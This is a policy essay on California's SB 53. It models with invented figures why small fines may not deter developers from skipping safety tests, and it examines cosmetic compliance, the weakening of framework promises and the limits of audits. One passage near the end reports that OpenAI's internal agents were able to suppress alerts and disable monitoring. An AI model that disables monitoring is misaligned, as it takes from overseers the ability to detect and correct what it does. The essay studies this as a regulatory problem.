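SB 53 punishes broken promises, but the penalty is small for a large developer. Suppose a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue is about to release a product that will earn $2.5 billion a year. Its framework requires a safety test that would delay the release by a week. Suppose also that if the company skips the test, there is a 50% chance that the attorney general finds out and wins the maximum fine of $1 million.

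cost of the delay: $2.5 billion ÷ 52 = about $48 million

expected fine: 50% × $1 million = $0.5 million

Waiting to run the test costs the company about 96 times as much as the expected fine. Catching the company every time would not change its decision, because the full $1 million fine is about 2% of that cost. At a 50% chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed $96 million for the test to be cheaper.

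Lost revenue overstates the cost of a delay, since some customers will buy a week later. But skipping the test would still be profitable if the delay cost as little as $1 million. In a close race, the delay could cost more than a week's revenue, because customers might sign long contracts with a competitor.

The European Union's fines are large enough to matter. The maximum for this company would be $1.5 billion, so the expected fine would exceed the cost of the delay if the chance of paying the maximum were more than about 3%.

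A company that breaks its framework may also lose customers and face lawsuits. Suppose exposure of the breach would cost this company 0.1% of a year's revenue, and one exposed breach in ten would lead to a lawsuit costing $300 million. Suppose also that having employees willing to report the skipped test would raise the chance of exposure from 50% to 80%.

| Consequence | Average cost if exposed | Expected cost at 50% | Expected cost at 80% |
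|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | $1 million | $0.5 million | $0.8 million |
| Lost customers | $50 million | $25 million | $40 million |
| Lawsuits | $30 million | $15 million | $24 million |
| Total | $81 million | $40.5 million | $64.8 million |

At 50%, skipping the test still costs less than the $48 million delay, but at 80% it costs more, so the company does better by running the test. The fine adds almost nothing in either case. Doubling it would add $0.5 million to the expected cost at 50%, whereas the employees' reports add about $24 million.

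The amounts for customers and lawsuits are invented, but the legal threat is real. According to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), Attorney General Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. Taking back the profit alone would not deter a breach, because a company that expects to get caught half the time would keep the profit the other half. An order to change how the company tests its models could cost more, since it might slow every later release.

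Employees may stay silent even when they know about a danger. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran cite a survey of crews at Transocean, the Deepwater Horizon's drilling contractor, conducted in the weeks before the rig exploded. About 46% of respondents felt that some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. SB 53 protects staff who work on catastrophic risk, but Winshell reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility.

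Some managers will obey a law even when breaking it would be profitable, and employees who want to run a test can now tell their managers that skipping it is illegal. A legal duty may therefore influence a company's behavior more than the fine alone would suggest, although competitive pressure could weaken this effect.

### Cosmetic compliance

A penalty for broken promises also affects which promises a company makes. Calcott (2010), in *Mandated self-regulation*, warns of cosmetic compliance, in which firms only appear to meet a legal duty to regulate themselves. This is symbolic adoption in a compulsory program. The following steps illustrate the danger with invented figures, not Calcott's equations.

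1. The law requires a firm to write a safety plan and follow it. The paperwork costs $2 million.
2. The precautions described in the plan cost another $30 million. They would save the firm $10 million in accidents and lawsuits, and save other people $100 million.
3. The regulator can read the plan but can't easily see the precautions. It has a 10% chance of discovering that a firm has not taken them, and the fine is $1 million.
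4. The firm compares its options. Taking the precautions costs it $2 million + $30 million − $10 million = $22 million. Doing only the paperwork costs $2 million + 10% × $1 million = $2.1 million.

The firm chooses the paperwork, although the precautions would be worth $110 million to it and everyone else combined. The law has produced a document and no safety. The firm will take the precautions only if:

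cost of precautions − the firm's own savings < chance of detection × penalty

A larger penalty, better inspection or greater savings from the precautions could each change the firm's decision. If the precautions saved the firm $35 million, it would take them even without the threat of a fine.

The firm can also lower the chance of detection. The easiest way is to promise "appropriate" precautions, so that the regulator struggles to prove a breach even after an inspection. Another is to spend money on hiding a breach among compliant activities. Heyes (1994) describes a plant with one illegal waste outlet among 20 legal ones. An inspector who checks a single outlet at random has a 1 in 21 chance of finding the illegal one. If the plant adds 20 dummy outlets, the chance falls to 1 in 41. A developer could similarly fill a long system card with tests that its model was certain to pass.

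The law sometimes directly rewards the appearance of compliance. American courts and regulators reduce or remove an organization's liability if it can show it had an "effective" internal compliance program. Krawiec argues in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* that there is little evidence that such programs reduce misconduct, and growing evidence that they don't. California's SB 813 creates a similar risk for AI, because a developer sued over harm from its models can cite a voluntary audit in court.

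Another economic model suggests that some firms' conduct could get worse after codification. In *A signaling motive for self-regulation in the shadow of coercion*, firms with high compliance costs regulate themselves first, to show regulators those costs and win lenient treatment. Once the rules are in place, these firms have less reason to keep up the effort. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, which fits the model's timing. However, the company gave other reasons, including its competitors' behavior, and it has since delayed training an AI model when no law required it to.

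### What to expect, and what would count against it

SB 53 requires every large developer it covers to publish a safety framework, even if the developer ignored the voluntary commitments. But developers still choose what to promise, so strong and weak frameworks should continue to coexist, now with the same legal status. Another round of scoring could disprove this prediction. SaferAI's 2025 scores ranged from 8% to 34%. If the weakest developers under SB 53 caught up with the strongest without a new minimum standard, the duty to publish would have achieved more than the older cases suggest.

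Compulsory frameworks will probably also lead developers to make vaguer promises, because precise ones are easier to break. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced what happened to individual promises when seven developers revised their frameworks. Of 306 material changes to existing promises, 230 weakened a promise, removed it, or moved it to another document or a nonbinding section. Developers repeatedly removed the numbers from thresholds. They also added 173 new promises.

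Developers were already weakening their promises before SB 53. In revisions before January 2026, 78% of changes weakened or removed a promise, compared with 72% in later revisions. There have been too few revisions to tell whether the law has had any effect. Zhu also relied on language models for much of the classification, and no other person coded the changes independently. The prediction would fail if developers began to restore numerical thresholds while the penalty remained in force. It would also be doubtful if documents that carry legal penalties stayed as precise as the same companies' other safety policies. OpenAI has both kinds of document, so its policies allow one such comparison.

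Whether developers keep their promises should depend heavily on inspection. In *Virtue or Else*, Ruvinsky summarizes Short and Toffel's study of American plants as evidence that regulators' monitoring did more than their threats to make firms follow through. Short told Ruvinsky that activists could provide "another set of eyeballs". The Midas Project monitors AI developers' published documents, but it can't watch a laboratory run a test. California can demand information after something has gone wrong. In September 2026, Attorney General Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI as part of an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). But SB 53 doesn't provide for routine inspections that might find a problem earlier.

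If inspection matters this much, developers are likely to break more promises about internal testing and monitoring than promises to publish. Illinois's first audits could contradict this prediction. Two cases already fit it poorly, because outsiders could easily see the omissions. OpenAI left its promised risk tiers out of three system cards. xAI published no explanation of its June 2026 framework, which contained 44 material changes by Zhu's count. SB 53 requires developers to justify material changes, but it doesn't define "material", and Zhu applied the word to individual promises rather than to the whole framework.

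Audits alone may add little. Economists found no detectable effect when Responsible Care made audits compulsory, although they could have missed a moderate one. Illinois's auditors should be better able to find broken commitments, but they can't do much about a framework whose commitments are too weak. This prediction would be wrong if audits repeatedly led developers to delay models or add safeguards that their frameworks had not required. A series of clean audit reports would not disprove it, because developers can easily comply with a vague framework.

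Developers will probably put most of their effort into preventing harms that would hurt their own business. Responsible Care seems to have worked better against accidents, which raise a firm's insurance and legal costs, than against pollution that mainly harmed other people. Similarly, a developer has strong reasons to prevent the theft of its model weights or to stop its models from breaking into other companies. It has less to lose from a biological attack that nobody can trace to its model. Lawsuits can shift some of the costs of harm to others onto developers. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments.

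The evidence for this prediction is mixed so far. OpenAI invested heavily in security after the Hugging Face break-in. But signatories of the White House commitments scored worst on protecting model weights, even though theft would directly harm them. Anthropic also strengthened its safeguards against biological misuse before any American law required it. The prediction would be wrong if developers consistently spent as much on preventing harm to strangers as on protecting themselves. Outsiders would need figures on staff and computing to judge this, and SB 53 does not require developers to publish them.

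### Where the comparison breaks down

Economists studied thousands of chemical plants, but only 12 AI developers had published frameworks by the end of 2025. If researchers compared six developers under a strict law with six under a weak one, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 1.8 standard deviations. The yearly gains from ISO 14001 were less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Researchers may not have two groups to compare, because the same laws cover most of the leading companies.

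The small number of AI companies could make enforcement easier, however. A regulator can know a dozen companies well, as INPO knew its 26 utilities. It could keep staff at every major laboratory, which would be impossible across the chemical industry. A determined regulator may therefore be able to do more than the cases of weak oversight suggest, although SB 53 does not give California that role.

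AI also has no equivalent of the Toxics Release Inventory. Researchers can score frameworks or count broken promises, but neither measures the remaining risk. A developer with a strict framework and a very capable model may pose a greater risk than one with a weak framework and a less capable model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, frameworks typically lack the numerical limits on risk that aviation and nuclear power use, and no standardized outside audits check whether developers comply.

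Catastrophes are too rare to show how well a safety framework works. Even with 304 serious accidents in their data, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran could estimate Responsible Care's benefit only roughly. Developers also have less reason to be cautious when the harm comes from rare, very large accidents. If a company worth $1 trillion released a model that caused $10 trillion in damage, its owners could lose at most a tenth of that amount. Even a company that weighed its own interests perfectly would therefore spend too little on prevention. Chemical firms face the same limit, but most of their accidents are small enough for them to pay for.

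AI changes much faster than a chemical plant does. Zhu collected 43 versions of the 12 developers' frameworks, including files that companies had altered without changing the version label. Some of the weakening may have corrected thresholds that no longer made sense. Researchers studying Responsible Care could follow roughly the same codes for a decade, but an AI framework may change twice before anyone finishes evaluating it.

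AI systems can also interfere with the evidence their developers are supposed to collect. According to Boone, Bonta's complaint notes that OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A developer could therefore break a promise to monitor its models without knowing it. The older cases offer little guidance on how to regulate that, because at a chemical plant only people, such as managers, can deceive an inspector.

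### Evidence from duties that nobody enforces

Supporters of disclosure laws can reply that a duty to publish produces useful evidence even if nobody collects a fine. Responsible Care gives them a strong precedent. The program's own reports could not show whether members polluted less, but economists found out because a separate law required plants to report their toxic releases publicly, whether or not they belonged to the program.

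Published frameworks have already been useful in this way. The Midas Project compared OpenAI's documents with its promises, and Zhu could measure revisions only because the texts were public. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* adds that when some developers publish detailed thresholds or hire outside auditors, it is harder for other companies to claim that such commitments are impractical. Investors can also use the documents to judge the risks they are taking on. A legislature later setting a minimum standard could start with the strictest promises that companies have managed to keep.

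But the reply is more convincing about promises than about dangers. Pho reported that the Hugging Face break-in fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. The Toxics Release Inventory was valuable because it named each plant and recorded its releases, but California's annual reports on AI incidents will leave out the companies' names.

Penalties may also lead developers to gather less evidence. If a bad test result would oblige a developer to hold back a model, the developer has a reason to run an easier test or none, unless its framework clearly requires the harder one. Lawmakers could limit this problem by requiring certain tests and protecting companies that promptly report bad results, while still punishing those that skip the tests or hide what they find.

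Even the public documents are hard to follow over time. Zhu examined eight revisions that developers had explained in some way. For 64% of the material changes, the explanation left out which promise had changed, the direction of the change, or both. The figure falls to 30% if mentioning the general kind of promise counts as enough. Developers were also more open about strengthening promises than about weakening them. The duty to justify changes has not visibly helped. By the stricter measure, explanations fell short for 60% of changes before SB 53 took effect and 67% afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

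Zhu proposes that developers list every material change to their frameworks and state whether it strengthens or weakens the promise. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California faces in implementing SB 53. Anthropic already publishes marked-up versions of many of its revisions, so listing changes can't be too burdensome. But it did not publish one for the February 2026 revision that removed its promise to pause. By Zhu's count, that revision made 86 material changes, and Anthropic's explanation did not clearly identify 58 of them.
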